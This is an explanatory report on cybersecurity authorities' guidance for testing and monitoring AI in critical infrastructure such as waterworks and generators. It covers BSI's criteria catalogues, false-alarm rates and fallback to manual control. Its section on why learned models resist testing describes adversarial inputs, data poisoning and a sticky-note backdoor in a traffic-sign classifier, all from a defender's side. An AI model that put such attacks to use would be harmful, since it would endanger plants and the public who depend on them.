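# Security and reliability guidance for AI in critical sectors from national cybersecurity authorities

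## What do cybersecurity authorities mean by reliable AI, and why are ordinary IT tests not enough?

National cybersecurity authorities are government bodies that advise on, and in some countries supervise, the security of a nation's computers and networks. Several now also publish advice on artificial intelligence (AI). Some of this advice concerns critical infrastructure, which means services such as electricity, water, transport, health care and finance, whose failure would seriously harm the public. Before using an AI system in a waterworks or a bank, an operator has to find out whether it will work, keep working and withstand attack. The tests that engineers and auditors developed for ordinary software can establish only part of this.

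### The authorities and their powers

Most of the advice comes from five bodies: the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the French agency ANSSI, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and Australia's cyber security centre, which is part of the Australian Signals Directorate. They often write together. Nine agencies from seven countries signed CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). It is for operators of operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes such as pumps and turbines. In a disclaimer, the agencies describe every action under the document as voluntary. ANSSI was not one of the nine, but it has written recommendations on AI programming assistants with BSI, according to *Artificial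 Intelligence*, BSI's overview of its AI work.

BSI can do more than advise. The current BSI Act (Lexmea, *BSI-Gesetz*, 2025) makes it the central national body for information security and ties its work to scientific and technical findings. Under the previous version, BSI's tasks included testing and evaluating IT systems, checking the federal government's own communications technology and setting minimum standards, according to the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2024). The current Act has separate parts on certification, which confirms that something meets set requirements, and supervision, which concerns how organisations protect themselves.

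Supervision expanded sharply in December 2025. Reed Smith's *Germany's NIS-2 Implementation Law enters into force* puts the number of supervised entities at roughly 29,500, up from about 4,500. Under Section 62, as given by Lexmea, BSI may check compliance and order measures where facts suggest that an "important" entity neglects certain duties. These are general security duties, and the Reed Smith article notes that the law does not target AI. A waterworks that runs an AI system must protect it as it protects its other systems, but the Act does not set a minimum accuracy for the model.

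On 29 July 2026 Bundesnetzagentur (2026), Germany's regulator for energy and telecommunications networks among others, announced that it had become the market surveillance authority for the EU's AI Act. BSI has a supporting role. Under the draft that lawyers described in Technology's Legal Edge's *Germany's AI Implementation Act* (2026), BSI and Bundesnetzagentur write joint cybersecurity guidelines for high-risk AI systems, while the financial supervisor BaFin writes its own for the banks, insurers and other firms it supervises. BSI will also monitor compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security rules for networked products, according to heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act*. A maker of a pump controller with built-in AI could therefore answer to two authorities for the same device, and BSI (2026) told the Bundestag in March that surveillance under the two laws would have to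 be coordinated smoothly.

Cybersecurity authorities have an institutional reason to care whether AI systems are reliable, and a more persuasive technical one. Arne Schönbohm, then BSI's president, gave the institutional reason in a press release from Fraunhofer IAIS (2019), a German research institute, when he said that requirements and standards for AI help to improve information security as society digitises. On the technical side, *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, by three BSI employees (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), points out that people can detect attacks on a complex model essentially only from its wrong behaviour, because inspecting the model reveals so little. A wrong output may come from a dirty sensor, a gap in the training data or an attacker, and these causes can look the same from outside. Catching an attacker therefore requires knowing how the model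 behaves when nobody is attacking it.

### Four properties in one water plant

A water treatment plant might use a model to set the chlorine dose from readings of flow, chlorine and turbidity (the cloudiness of the water).

First, suppose the chlorine sensor sticks at a low value and the dose keeps rising. This is a problem of functional safety, which means protecting people and property from physical harm caused by a malfunctioning system. The nine agencies use the word "safety" only in this sense and refer to IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems. Much of the protection can come from outside the model. For example, a fixed limit on the dosing pump caps the dose no matter how wrong the model's output is.

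Now suppose nothing breaks, but the developers trained the model on data from summer and autumn. In spring the river is colder and full of sediment, so the model gets the doses wrong more often. This is a failure of reliability. Reliability means performing the intended function at the required level, for a stated time and under stated conditions. A supplier who promised a certain accuracy for summer water has still kept that promise, so the operator has to set the level, period and conditions before testing reliability. The OT principles define safety and security in their appendix but not reliability, although they list it as a risk and warn that AI "may not be reliable enough to independently make critical decisions" in industry.

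A manipulated reading threatens robustness, which means keeping performance acceptable when inputs are noisy, unusual or deliberately altered. Someone with access to the sensor line could choose a shift in the turbidity value that looks like normal fluctuation but makes the model's output wrong. The review *AI Trustworthiness in Manufacturing* uses the term similarly broadly, to cover execution errors and unfamiliar data as well as attacks.

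An intruder with a stolen password can simply copy the plant's data, replace the model or switch it off. These actions damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, the properties that make up security. Conventional practice works against such attacks, and CISA and its partners stress that access control, auditing and encryption still apply to AI systems.

The events overlap, since a manipulated reading is also a breach of integrity and may end in physical harm. It is still useful to keep the properties apart, because success in one is weak evidence of success in another. A penetration test that finds no way into the network does not show how the model performs during snowmelt. A model that is right 99.9 per cent of the time is unsafe if the remaining errors poison people. A plant with a sound limit on its pump can be safe even if its model is nearly useless.

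### Why a learned model resists testing

A person writes the rules of a conventional program. Berghoff and colleagues explain that the developer of a neural network instead chooses the required performance, the training data and a learning algorithm. The algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters, about 60 million of them in one widely used image classifier, until the results are good enough. A separate test set measures the final performance. Nobody writes the network's rules, so a reviewer has no text to compare with the specification.

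Testers also cannot try every input. An early network for handwritten digits takes images of 28 by 28 pixels at 8 bits each, which allows 2⁶²⁷² different inputs. For a small colour photograph, the exponent exceeds 1.2 million. Even at the water plant, ten sensors with 4,096 possible values each allow 2¹²⁰ combinations. Testing them all at a billion per second would take more than 10¹⁹ years.

Ordinary programs and neural networks both have more possible inputs than anyone can try, but the tester of an ordinary program can read its branches to decide what to test. If the code treats every turbidity value above a limit alike, a few tests on either side of the limit and one exactly on it check much of that behavior. A neural network has no such branches to read. Its boundaries between outputs are approximations fitted to training data that leaves out most possible inputs, and the tester does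 not know where those boundaries are.

An attacker can make a model give a wrong output by deliberately altering its input, which is then called an adversarial input. With full access to the model, the attacker calculates how each input value affects the output and changes the values in the most damaging direction. An attacker without access can train a substitute model on similar data, find adversarial inputs for it, and use them against the original, often successfully. Such inputs rarely occur by chance, so a test with random noise can miss them entirely. Attacks in the physical world are harder than digital ones because viewing angle, dirt and temperature interfere, but Berghoff and colleagues cite several that succeeded.

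BSI measured this effect in a trial audit of a traffic-sign classifier, described in *Towards Secure AI Systems* (von Twickel, 2023), a presentation to a conference of the EU's cybersecurity agency. Accuracy was above 99 per cent under standard conditions. In heavy rain the model classified 2,031 of 2,580 samples correctly (78.72 per cent), and under an adversarial attack it classified 552 correctly (21.40 per cent). The auditors required 90 per cent in each case, so the model failed both tests. The audit was an exercise on a research data set of German road signs, not a test of a product, and the project set its own threshold. The same unchanged model produced all three results, and a conventional acceptance test might well have measured only accuracy under standard conditions.

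Data poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker manipulates the training data to influence the model. Crude poisoning lowers overall accuracy and shows up in testing. Poisoning that affects only one class, such as stop signs, is harder to spot, and a backdoor is harder still. Berghoff and colleagues give the example of a model that reads a stop sign as a speed limit of 100 whenever the sign has a yellow sticky note on it, but otherwise works as expected. The usual test data contain no sticky notes, so the model passes. Scanning the program code would not help either, because the damage is in the data and, after training, in the parameters. Many developers make the problem worse by using data sets or pre-trained networks from suppliers they cannot check.

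Finally, a model can lose accuracy over time without any change to its code. This model drift happens as operating data depart from the training data, and the OT principles mention altered production processes as one cause. IT departments commonly retest software after someone has changed it, but in the plant with the spring river, the program, parameters and checksum are the same as in summer and only the water has changed. Drift goes unnoticed unless someone compares the model's outputs with reality during operation, and many firms do not seem equipped to do this. *Nur jedes zehnte Unternehmen gegen KI-gestützte Angriffe gerüstet* (TÜV-Verband and BSI, 2026) reports a survey of more than 500 German companies with at least 20 employees. Among those using AI, 52 per cent said that they test applications for security and other criteria before use, but only 40 per cent log or monitor their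 use. The survey covers businesses in general, so operators of critical infrastructure may do better.

Berghoff and colleagues call a good result on the test set a heuristic guarantee, meaning that it gives grounds for expecting similar results on similar data but does not formally prove that the model is correct or robust. A model may do well because it has learned an accidental pattern. If the plant's crew always cleaned the turbidity sensor on Mondays, a network might base the dose on the day of the week and still score well on test data from the same plant.

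The difficulty varies with the kind of AI. The same BSI employees note that for tabular data, decision trees and lists of rules perform better than complex networks in most cases, and people can read them. Sensor records in a waterworks are largely tabular, so its operator may avoid much of the opacity by choosing the simplest model that does the job. A readable model can still drift, though, and an attacker can still poison its data. Researchers have also proved mathematically that some networks resist attack within fixed limits. But in 2020 Berghoff and colleagues knew of no defence that reliably withstood an attacker who understood how it worked, and they recommended combining several measures at different levels.

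### The gap that BSI describes

BSI says existing standards for conventional IT systems "cannot be directly transferred to modern AI systems", because AI systems are structured differently. This makes it hard for companies, consumers and public authorities to judge the security of an AI system for a particular use. It argues that auditors need suitable and reliable test criteria, methods and tools before they can examine such systems and BSI can issue security certificates. In 2019, BSI set up a Centre of Excellence for Artificial Intelligence to coordinate this work. The centre's first product was a catalogue of criteria for cloud-based AI services.

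The traffic-sign audit illustrates the three missing items. A criterion is a checkable statement, for instance that accuracy stays above 90 per cent in heavy rain. The method is the procedure for gathering evidence, such as running a fixed number of rainy images through the model and counting the errors, and the tools are the software for doing so. The auditors relied on a requirement that performance comply only with "the allowed worst-case error", so somebody had to choose both the rain condition and the 90 per cent limit. The same model would have passed that test if the limit had been 75 per cent.

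Progress since 2019 has been partial. In June 2023 von Twickel still described the methods and tools for auditing AI as either missing or not yet practical enough. In December 2025 the OT principles noted that international technical standards for AI were broadly aligned to office-type IT environments rather than industrial plants. The testing company TÜV SÜD has also stated that only a limited number of established procedures turn AI test results into usable evidence for conformity assessment, the formal process of showing that a product meets specified requirements. TÜV SÜD was advertising a new testing partnership at the time and had a commercial interest in pointing to a shortage, but its account agrees with what the authorities, which had nothing to sell, have published.

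### Guidance, catalogues, standards and law

An operator looking for test requirements will find them in documents of very different force.

| Kind of document | Who writes it | Does it bind? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Cybersecurity authorities, often jointly | No | Usually nobody |
| Criteria catalogue | An authority, often with outside specialists | Only if a contract or a regulator demands it | Usually an auditor |
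| Technical standard | Expert committees at standards bodies | Only if a law or contract makes it compulsory | The provider or an independent certifier |
| Law | Parliaments and the EU's legislators | Yes | Public authorities and courts |

Guidance lists what an operator should consider but seldom explains how to measure it. Criteria catalogues go further. d-fine's *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* gives requirements, suitable test methods, possible tools and references to existing rules for each criterion. Standards are meant to reflect wider agreement, and the German standards body DIN describes them as the basis for certifying AI applications. In the EU, once the Official Journal cites a harmonised standard, a provider who follows it is presumed to conform to the legal requirements that the standard covers.

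A text can also move from one row of the table to another. In May 2026 the cybersecurity authorities of the G7 countries and the European Commission published joint guidance on what to include in a "software bill of materials" for AI, which lists a system's models, data sets and other components. BSI and its Italian counterpart led the work. The guidance is not binding by itself, but buyers can already write its contents into contracts. IT-Administrator's *G7 fordert mehr Einblick in KI-Systeme* reported that some G7 countries may also make parts of it compulsory through national rules.

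## What are operators of critical infrastructure told to test before they rely on AI?

CISA and eight partner agencies published the main joint advice on such testing, the OT principles, on 3 December 2025. The agencies set out the order in which an operator should test an AI system and what to watch once it is running, but they mostly let the operator decide how good the results have to be.

### What the principles cover

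The agencies wrote the guidance for owners and operators of critical infrastructure, not for the companies that develop models. It focuses on machine learning, in which a system derives its behaviour from data; large language models (LLMs), which generate text in answer to a prompt; and AI agents, which can act on their own. Operators may also apply the advice to statistical models and rule-based automation, which plants have used for many years. The guidance does not cover fairness, bias or harmful content. Later American guidance may call the same technology "super intelligence". An executive order of 29 September 2026 tells federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*.

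The advice is grouped under four principles. Operators should understand AI and train their staff in it; consider whether a particular use makes sense in OT; establish governance and assurance, which includes testing; and build oversight and failsafes into the finished system. A failsafe brings a process to a safe state, or returns it to conventional or manual control, when a component fails.

BP, Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks, Palo Alto Networks and some Australian infrastructure organisations contributed to the text. All the named companies except BP sell network or security products, which may be partly why the advice on network design is more concrete than the advice on measuring a model's performance.

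### Where AI sits in an industrial network

The agencies sort AI uses by the Purdue Model, a common way of dividing an industrial network into levels, from the machinery up to the head office.

| Level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Data for training predictive models or spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Devices that regulate one process or line | Small pre-trained models for anomaly detection, load balancing or keeping a known safe state |
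| 2: local supervision | Control systems and operators' screens for one process | Early signs of equipment faults, with an alert to the operator |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Systems that store and manage data for the site | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office IT | Language models and agents for business processes; analysis of combined OT and IT data |

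Predictive models are typically used at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant.

The level affects what a test has to establish. If a maintenance model at level 3 makes a bad forecast, a planner may have days to notice. A model in a level 1 controller can act before anyone checks a screen, so its timing matters as much as its accuracy, and protection against its errors has to be automatic.

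Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, argued in CyberScoop's *New cybersecurity guidance paves the way for AI in critical infrastructure* that the agencies treat AI as an adviser rather than a controller. That describes their general preference, but their wording does not rule out AI control. They tell operators to "limit" active control by AI without a human in the loop, and one of their level 1 examples is load balancing, which is a control task.

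For models outside the plant network, the agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out and the AI system has no permanent access back in. This also makes testing easier, because a model that can only read exported data cannot open a valve. Testers can concentrate on whether the model gives bad advice and what people do with that advice.

### Does the plant need AI at all?

Before testing a model, the operator should compare it with established technology. The agencies list security, performance, complexity, cost and effect on safety as points of comparison, and also ask whether the organisation can maintain an AI system. The US National Security Agency, one of the nine agencies, set a looser condition in its press release, advising operators to integrate AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks (NSA, 2025). A system could meet that condition and still be a worse choice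 than established technology. For example, if a simple vibration alarm with a fixed limit already catches most bearing faults, a model that catches a few more may be beneficial on balance but not worth the extra hardware, software and openings for attackers.

The agencies illustrate the assessment with a fictional operator whose industrial generators fail too often. The operator wants an AI system that detects potential failures 30 days in advance. The system needs past sensor readings and maintenance records, and must process large amounts of data almost in real time. Data collection must not use more than 80 per cent of the network's bandwidth, and false alarms must be "rare". The project counts as a success if downtime falls by 25 per cent, maintenance costs fall by 15 per cent and overall equipment effectiveness, a combined measure of how productively a machine runs, rises by 10 per cent.

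These targets call for different tests. The operator can check the 30-day warning before installing anything by replaying old records. For each known failure, the operator cuts off the sensor data 30 days earlier and sees whether the model would have raised an alarm. Old records can't show whether the downtime and cost targets will be met, because that depends on what the maintenance crew does with the warnings. The operator can judge those targets only after months of operation, and only against a sound baseline. Suppose downtime averages 300 hours a year but happened to reach 400 in the year before installation. A return to the average would meet the 25 per cent target even if the model contributed nothing.

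The example has two other weaknesses. The agencies give a figure for bandwidth but do not say how many erroneous alarms count as "rare", although whether a crew can use the system depends largely on that number. They also list only one risk, that the operator replaces equipment too early, and omit the risk that a generator fails without warning, which the operator is buying the system to prevent.

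### From the test bench to the running plant

Testing should begin on infrastructure built for testing. The agencies recommend simple, low-fidelity tests at this stage because testers can repeat them quickly. For example, a program could feed recorded flow and turbidity values into a waterworks' chlorine-dosing model and check the dose it proposes. Where physical effects do not matter, software copies of the plant's controllers speed up testing.

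An operator that cannot build a test bench may instead work with the vendor to find out how it tested the system and with which operating systems and communication protocols. This matters because many plants rely on old equipment without standardised data formats, and a good result on the vendor's current hardware may not carry over to a controller from the 1990s. The agencies also advise operators to use their contracts to require vendors to explain what AI their products contain and where the models are hosted, and to report any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The operator should control the conditions for switching AI features on and off.

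As the system matures, testing moves to realistic equipment that is still separate from the running plant. This includes hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which engineers connect a real device to a simulation. In the waterworks, the real dosing controller would receive simulated sensor readings and send its commands to a simulated pump. Testers could then freeze a sensor, delay the model's output or cut the connection without risking anyone's drinking water. The agencies specifically mention latency (the delay before an output arrives) and interoperability with existing systems. If the controller needs a new value every second and the model takes three seconds to produce one, the model is unsuitable no matter how accurate it is.

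The agencies say operators should move the system into production only after "sufficient" testing elsewhere, and should then test it further in production. They do not define "sufficient" or describe the production test. One cautious approach for a maintenance model is to run it on live data, withhold its warnings from the crew for a time and compare them with later failures. Once the crew starts acting on warnings, it is harder to tell whether they were right. If the crew replaces a bearing and the generator keeps running, the warning may have been right or the bearing may have been fine. Examining the old bearing for wear helps, but not every fault leaves such evidence. Withholding warnings may also let a predicted failure happen, so this method is better suited to generators with a spare.

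Testing continues after the system goes live. The operator should keep an inventory of AI components and everything that depends on them, log inputs and outputs, and record the AI's actions under an identity separate from those of people and other machines. For a maintenance model with read-only access, the agencies suggest statistical process control, which establishes the normal range of the predicted downtime and flags values outside it. They also suggest dashboards, a full audit trail and regular exercises in which specialists attack the system to find weaknesses.

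Statistical process control catches unusual predictions but can miss drift when predictions still look normal, so the operator still has to compare past predictions with what happened to the machines. The agencies also tell operators to keep refining models with new plant data. Each update changes the model, which is presumably why the agencies want operators to validate models in simulation before each deployment.

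### How much is an alarm worth?

The agencies say that operators must know how often a system raises an alarm when there is no fault (a false positive) and how often it misses a fault (a false negative). Operators must also know how the false positives compare with "the base rate of true positives", which is how common faults are. The agencies do not work through an example, but their generator case could be used for one.

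Suppose an operator has 1,000 generators, of which 10 will fail within the next 30 days. A model flags 9 of those 10, but it also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 990 healthy generators, or 49.5 on average. Only about 15 per cent of its 58.5 alarms are therefore correct. If it wrongly flagged only 0.5 per cent of healthy generators, it would raise about 5 false alarms, and about 65 per cent of all its alarms would be correct.

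In general, if *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of real faults that the model flags and *f* the share of healthy machines that it wrongly flags, then

share of alarms that are right = *d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

| | 5% wrongly flagged | 0.5% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Failing generators flagged | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Healthy generators flagged | 49.5 of 990 | 4.95 of 990 |
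| Alarms that are right | about 15% | about 65% |
| All verdicts that are right | about 95% | about 99.4% |

The last row of the table is the figure that a supplier might advertise as accuracy, but it is a poor guide here. A model that never raised an alarm would be useless, yet it would be right about 990 of the 1,000 generators, and its accuracy of 99 per cent would beat that of the model in the left-hand column.

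If one inspection takes four hours, the maintenance crew spends about 200 hours on false alarms with the first model and 20 with the second. The operator also has to ask how often the model assesses each generator. If it assesses every generator daily and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the healthy ones each time, there are about 50 false flags a day rather than 50 a month. A false-positive rate in a contract therefore means little without the number of assessments it applies to.

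The problem is worse in a control room, where systems check many signals continuously. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a body of the Institution of Chemical Engineers, sets a target of about one alarm per ten minutes for each operator's console, on the reasoning that an operator needs about that long to assess a situation, act and see the process recover. More than ten alarms in ten minutes count as a flood. The maintenance model was fairly useful with a false alarm rate of 0.5 per cent, but a model that checks 1,000 signals once a minute at that rate would produce 50 false alarms in ten minutes, five times the flood limit, even with nothing wrong in the plant. To stay at one false alarm per ten minutes, it could be wrong in only 0.01 per cent of its checks.

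Too many alarms also change how people behave. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that operators who face poor alarms in normal operation stop believing them and get used to ignoring them. CISA and its partners list alarm errors among the risks of AI because they add to operators' mental load and can lead to further human error.

The 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, is an extreme case of alarm overload, though it did not involve AI. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, a lightning strike upset the plant, and for several hours alarms came more than once every two to three seconds. Operators missed the liquid building up in a vessel. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two of them had to deal with 275 alarms. Many of these may well have been correct, so a high share of true alarms is not enough if operators receive too many in total.

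A supplier can reduce false alarms by raising the model's alarm threshold, but this will usually lose some real warnings too. Suppose the stricter setting wrongly flags 0.5 per cent instead of 5 per cent, but catches only 7 failures instead of 9. The operator saves about 45 needless inspections and misses 2 more failures. The stricter setting is then cheaper only if a failure costs less than about 22 inspections, which is doubtful for a large generator. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* supports tolerating some false alarms. In that research, a ratio of four false alarms to each missed event improved both accuracy and performance on a second task, and systems prone to misses appeared to harm performance. The paper also recommends that designers study each system in its own setting, so the ratio is not a general target.

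In *Why is alarm management an issue?*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive states that every alarm should be useful and relevant, have a defined response, and leave enough time for that response. A plant can check any new alarm against these criteria. A forecast of a failure in 30 days hardly belongs on the screen of an operator who has to react within minutes, but it could go to the maintenance planner as a work order. The plant also has to try the alarms on its own staff, because counting alarms does not show whether operators understand them. Inspections often find that operators misunderstand an alarm or are unsure what to do, according to a 2026 conference abstract published by EEMUA, an association of engineering equipment users.

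### Human approval and fallback

The agencies rely heavily on people to catch what tests miss. For passive systems, which only make recommendations, they suggest putting the recommendations through the plant's existing process for approving changes. They are more cautious about active systems, which influence control directly, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Where AI changes control logic, the operator should build in points where a person can intervene, using safety limits or readings from other sensors. Utility Dive reported this as a requirement that AI never take a potentially dangerous action without human oversight, but the agencies' wording is softer.

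A person's approval of an AI recommendation is useful only if they can judge it. The agencies want staff to learn to check an AI's output against independent evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration readings or what they see and hear at the machine. They also warn that people who rely heavily on AI lose the manual skills they will need when it fails.

Even a good model and an attentive person may perform worse together than expected. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley had people decide whether a signal was present, either alone or with an automated aid that was right 60, 85 or 96 per cent of the time. The aids at 85 and 96 per cent improved people's performance. Earlier studies had found that people with such aids still fall well short of what they could achieve if they used the information optimally, and the experiment tested whether this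 also holds at other levels of reliability. Trained plant staff, unlike laboratory participants, know their equipment and bear the consequences, but an infrastructure operator that plans to rely on human approval should still measure how well the person and the model perform together. The agencies' advice on staged testing covers servers, controllers and hardware but does not mention trials with the people who will approve the outputs.

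The agencies advise operators to "identify and deploy thresholds" for returning the plant to control without AI, for example when the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety limits. They also want operators to update existing safety procedures and incident plans to cover the new ways the system can fail and the steps for bypassing or replacing it.

A fallback threshold works only if the plant can measure performance in time. In a waterworks, a downstream chlorine sensor soon detects a wrong dose, so the plant can switch to the old controller automatically. A generator forecast can take up to 30 days to prove right or wrong, so the operator needs indirect signs of poor performance, such as missing sensor data, inputs outside the range of the training data or a sudden rise in the number of alarms.

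The operator should also set separate thresholds for leaving and resuming AI control. With a single threshold, the system would keep switching back and forth if its performance hovered near that level. Alarm engineers already avoid this problem by using two thresholds. Under the IChemE definition, an alarm flood begins when there are more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends only when the rate falls below five in ten minutes.

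Finally, operators need something to fall back on if the AI fails. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* describes CI Fortify, a CISA initiative launched in May 2026 that asks operators to plan for running safely for weeks or months while cut off from outside networks, and to rehearse the change to manual operation in case isolation fails. Few seem ready for this. In a SANS Institute survey, only 15 per cent of respondents said that their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, cited the figure in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026). The figure concerns manual operation in general, not the failure of an AI system. If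 an AI system fails, a plant that has kept its conventional controller installed, maintained and tested can switch to that, which is easier, and may not need to run by hand. An operator that removes the old controller to save money loses this option.

### Language models, explanations and standards

The agencies' firmest judgement is that large language models (LLMs) and similar systems "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT, partly because AI can invent plausible but false information. They also note that developers usually build some randomness into LLMs, so the same input can produce different outputs. This complicates testing, because one correct answer does not establish that the next answer to the same question will be correct.

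The wording covers only decisions about safety, so an LLM may still draft a work order or search a manual. Some uses are harder to classify, such as when an LLM summarises an alarm log and a person then decides whether to shut down a turbine. The person formally makes the decision, but a summary that omits the crucial alarm may determine it. The agencies warn that false information given to decision makers can lead to unsafe conditions and damaged equipment, so an operator has reason to test an advisory LLM too. The agencies' judgement about safety decisions dates from December 2025, and they name no level of performance at which they would change it.

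The agencies recommend that operators request clear documentation of how an AI system reached its output, and that they explore models and tools that make decisions easier to understand. But they also call it an open question whether such techniques would be adequate for operational technology (OT). Developers design explanation tools mainly to understand their own models, whereas a shift operator has to decide within minutes whether to trust one output. While the question remains open, checking the output against a second sensor is safer than relying on the system's explanation.

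Standards offer limited help. Existing AI standards are a poor match for industrial plants, and the agencies warn that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards for critical infrastructure. They list three documents from the European standards body ETSI as leading technical standards, but all three concern security. An operator who follows them may be better protected against poisoned data but still not know how many false alarms to accept.

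### Who should set the pass marks?

The principles contain no numerical pass marks outside the fictional example. The agencies do not say how many cases a test set should contain, how long a production trial should last or how a test in a power station should differ from one in a railway signal box. They note that each sector has its own safe states and procedures, and they leave the details to operators.

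A national limit on false positives would be too lax for one operator and needlessly strict for another, because the share of alarms that are correct depends on how many machines are about to fail. When 1 per cent of generators are about to fail, the model that wrongly flags 5 per cent of healthy machines is right in only 15 per cent of its alarms. In an old fleet where 10 per cent are about to fail, the same model would be right in 67 per cent. A missed failure also matters more in a hospital's only backup generator than in one of twelve at a factory.

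Operators also know things about their plants that a national authority does not. The agencies point out that only people with experience of the plant can supply the specialised knowledge needed for good data, including knowledge of rare situations that affect safety. A fixed pass mark could quickly become outdated, and suppliers might tune their models to the official test rather than to the plant.

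The US Department of Homeland Security took the same position earlier, in its 2024 guidelines *Mitigating AI Risk*. It called AI risks "highly contextual" and told operators to account for their own circumstances. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Rolls Out New Guidelines to Mitigate AI Risks*, the guidelines cover three dangers: attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design and implementation of those systems.

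The weakness of this approach is that many operators are unlikely to manage tasks such as calculating an acceptable false-positive rate. Utility Dive notes that many infrastructure providers, especially in the water sector, have very small security budgets and no dedicated security staff. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) describes attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the affected devices should not have been connected to the internet, and many had default passwords or none.

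The OT engineer Sam Maesschalck said in Digital Watch's *NSA warns AI poses new risks for operational technology* that adding AI before fixing poor data feeds and incomplete equipment lists could undermine both security and efficiency. Without a complete list, an operator cannot tell whether a test covers all the equipment in its plant.

Small operators also see too few failures to test against. At the rate in the generator example, a company with 20 generators would see one failure every five months on average, so it would need more than four years to see ten.

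Government departments with far more resources have also struggled to assess AI risk. *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, the audit body of Congress, examined 17 assessments of AI risk in critical infrastructure that federal agencies had prepared by January 2024. None measured both the likelihood and severity of harm, and only one identified likelihood at all. The agencies had only 90 days and a template that did not fully cover these points, which partly explains the result. But without estimates of both likelihood and severity, nobody can derive a sensible pass mark for a sector.

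Alarm management offers a workable compromise. The IChemE Safety Centre publishes figures for target, sub-optimal and poor performance, and tells industries and smaller plants outside its main scope to adjust them to their circumstances. Cybersecurity authorities and sector regulators could do the same for common uses of AI by publishing a default limit on false alarms, a minimum number of past failures to include in testing, and a step-by-step method for adjusting both. A small waterworks could then use the defaults, and a large power company could depart from them if it documented why.

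## How does Germany's cybersecurity office turn trustworthiness into criteria an auditor can check?

The joint OT principles leave operators to work out their own test criteria. BSI has been writing such criteria since 2021, in five catalogues for different kinds of AI and different users.

| Catalogue | Date | Subject | Size and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC4 | February 2021 | Cloud services that use machine learning | Seven areas; BSI has decided not to update it |
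| Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance | June 2025 | AI in banks and insurers | Almost 100 criteria in ten areas |
| Criteria catalogue for generative AI in administration | 2025 | Generative AI in federal bodies | Non-binding guide, in German only |
| QUAIDAL | July 2025 (draft) | Training data | Ten quality criteria, 143 metrics and methods |
| A5 | Summer 2026 (draft) | AI systems of any kind | Baseline module; comments closed on 31 August 2026 |

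None of the five is specifically for power, water or transport, so operators in those sectors have to take criteria from catalogues written for other users or work with the A5 draft.

### AIC4 and the cloud customer

A water company that uses a cloud provider's demand forecasting service cannot inspect the training data, repeat the provider's tests or see who has access to the model. BSI's *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* (2021) is meant for such customers. An independent auditor checks the service against the criteria, and the customer reads the audit report.

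AIC4 extends C5, BSI's general catalogue for cloud security. BSI's question-and-answer page, *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, uses risk management as an example. C5 criterion OIS-06 requires the provider to manage its risks systematically. AIC4 presupposes this, and its criterion SR-02 also requires the provider to consider attacks specific to AI. A customer usually needs both audit reports, because a provider could protect its model against such attacks and still leave an administrator's account unprotected.

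The AIC4 criteria cover security and robustness, performance and functionality, reliability, data quality, data management, explainability and bias. Many of them concern what the provider does rather than how well the model performs. Explainability criteria EX-01 and EX-02 require the provider to analyse whether its models need explaining and, if they do, to take suitable measures. A provider that finds no need can presumably meet the criteria without explaining anything. BSI acknowledges that the provider's decisions largely shape these criteria, so it wants the audit report to record the need for explanation, the measures and their limits.

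The robustness criteria similarly require the provider to analyse what could happen if the model is not robust, adopt safeguards and tell customers how much protection those safeguards give. BSI says it is still unclear whether, or how far, anyone can audit robustness or explainability, because researchers have not yet settled basic questions about neural networks.

Auditors can formally check a cloud service against AIC4, which BSI says is not possible with ALTAI, a list of questions from the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI. ALTAI helps companies assess the risks of their own systems and also covers ecological and ethical matters. A company that builds on a cloud service could use an AIC4 report to answer the ALTAI questions that require information only the provider has.

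AIC4's scope is somewhat dated. BSI wrote it with image classification and text and speech processing in mind, and did not explicitly focus on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Developers now routinely use reinforcement learning to train large language models, so an auditor would have to adapt parts of the catalogue to them. BSI decided against an update because international work on test criteria and methods is still moving quickly, and it wanted AIC4 to contribute to that work rather than compete with it. The heise online article *BSI defines when a cloud is truly sovereign* reports that BSI recently updated C5, so anyone combining the new C5 with the 2021 AIC4 should check that the references between them still match.

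### How an ISAE 3000 audit works

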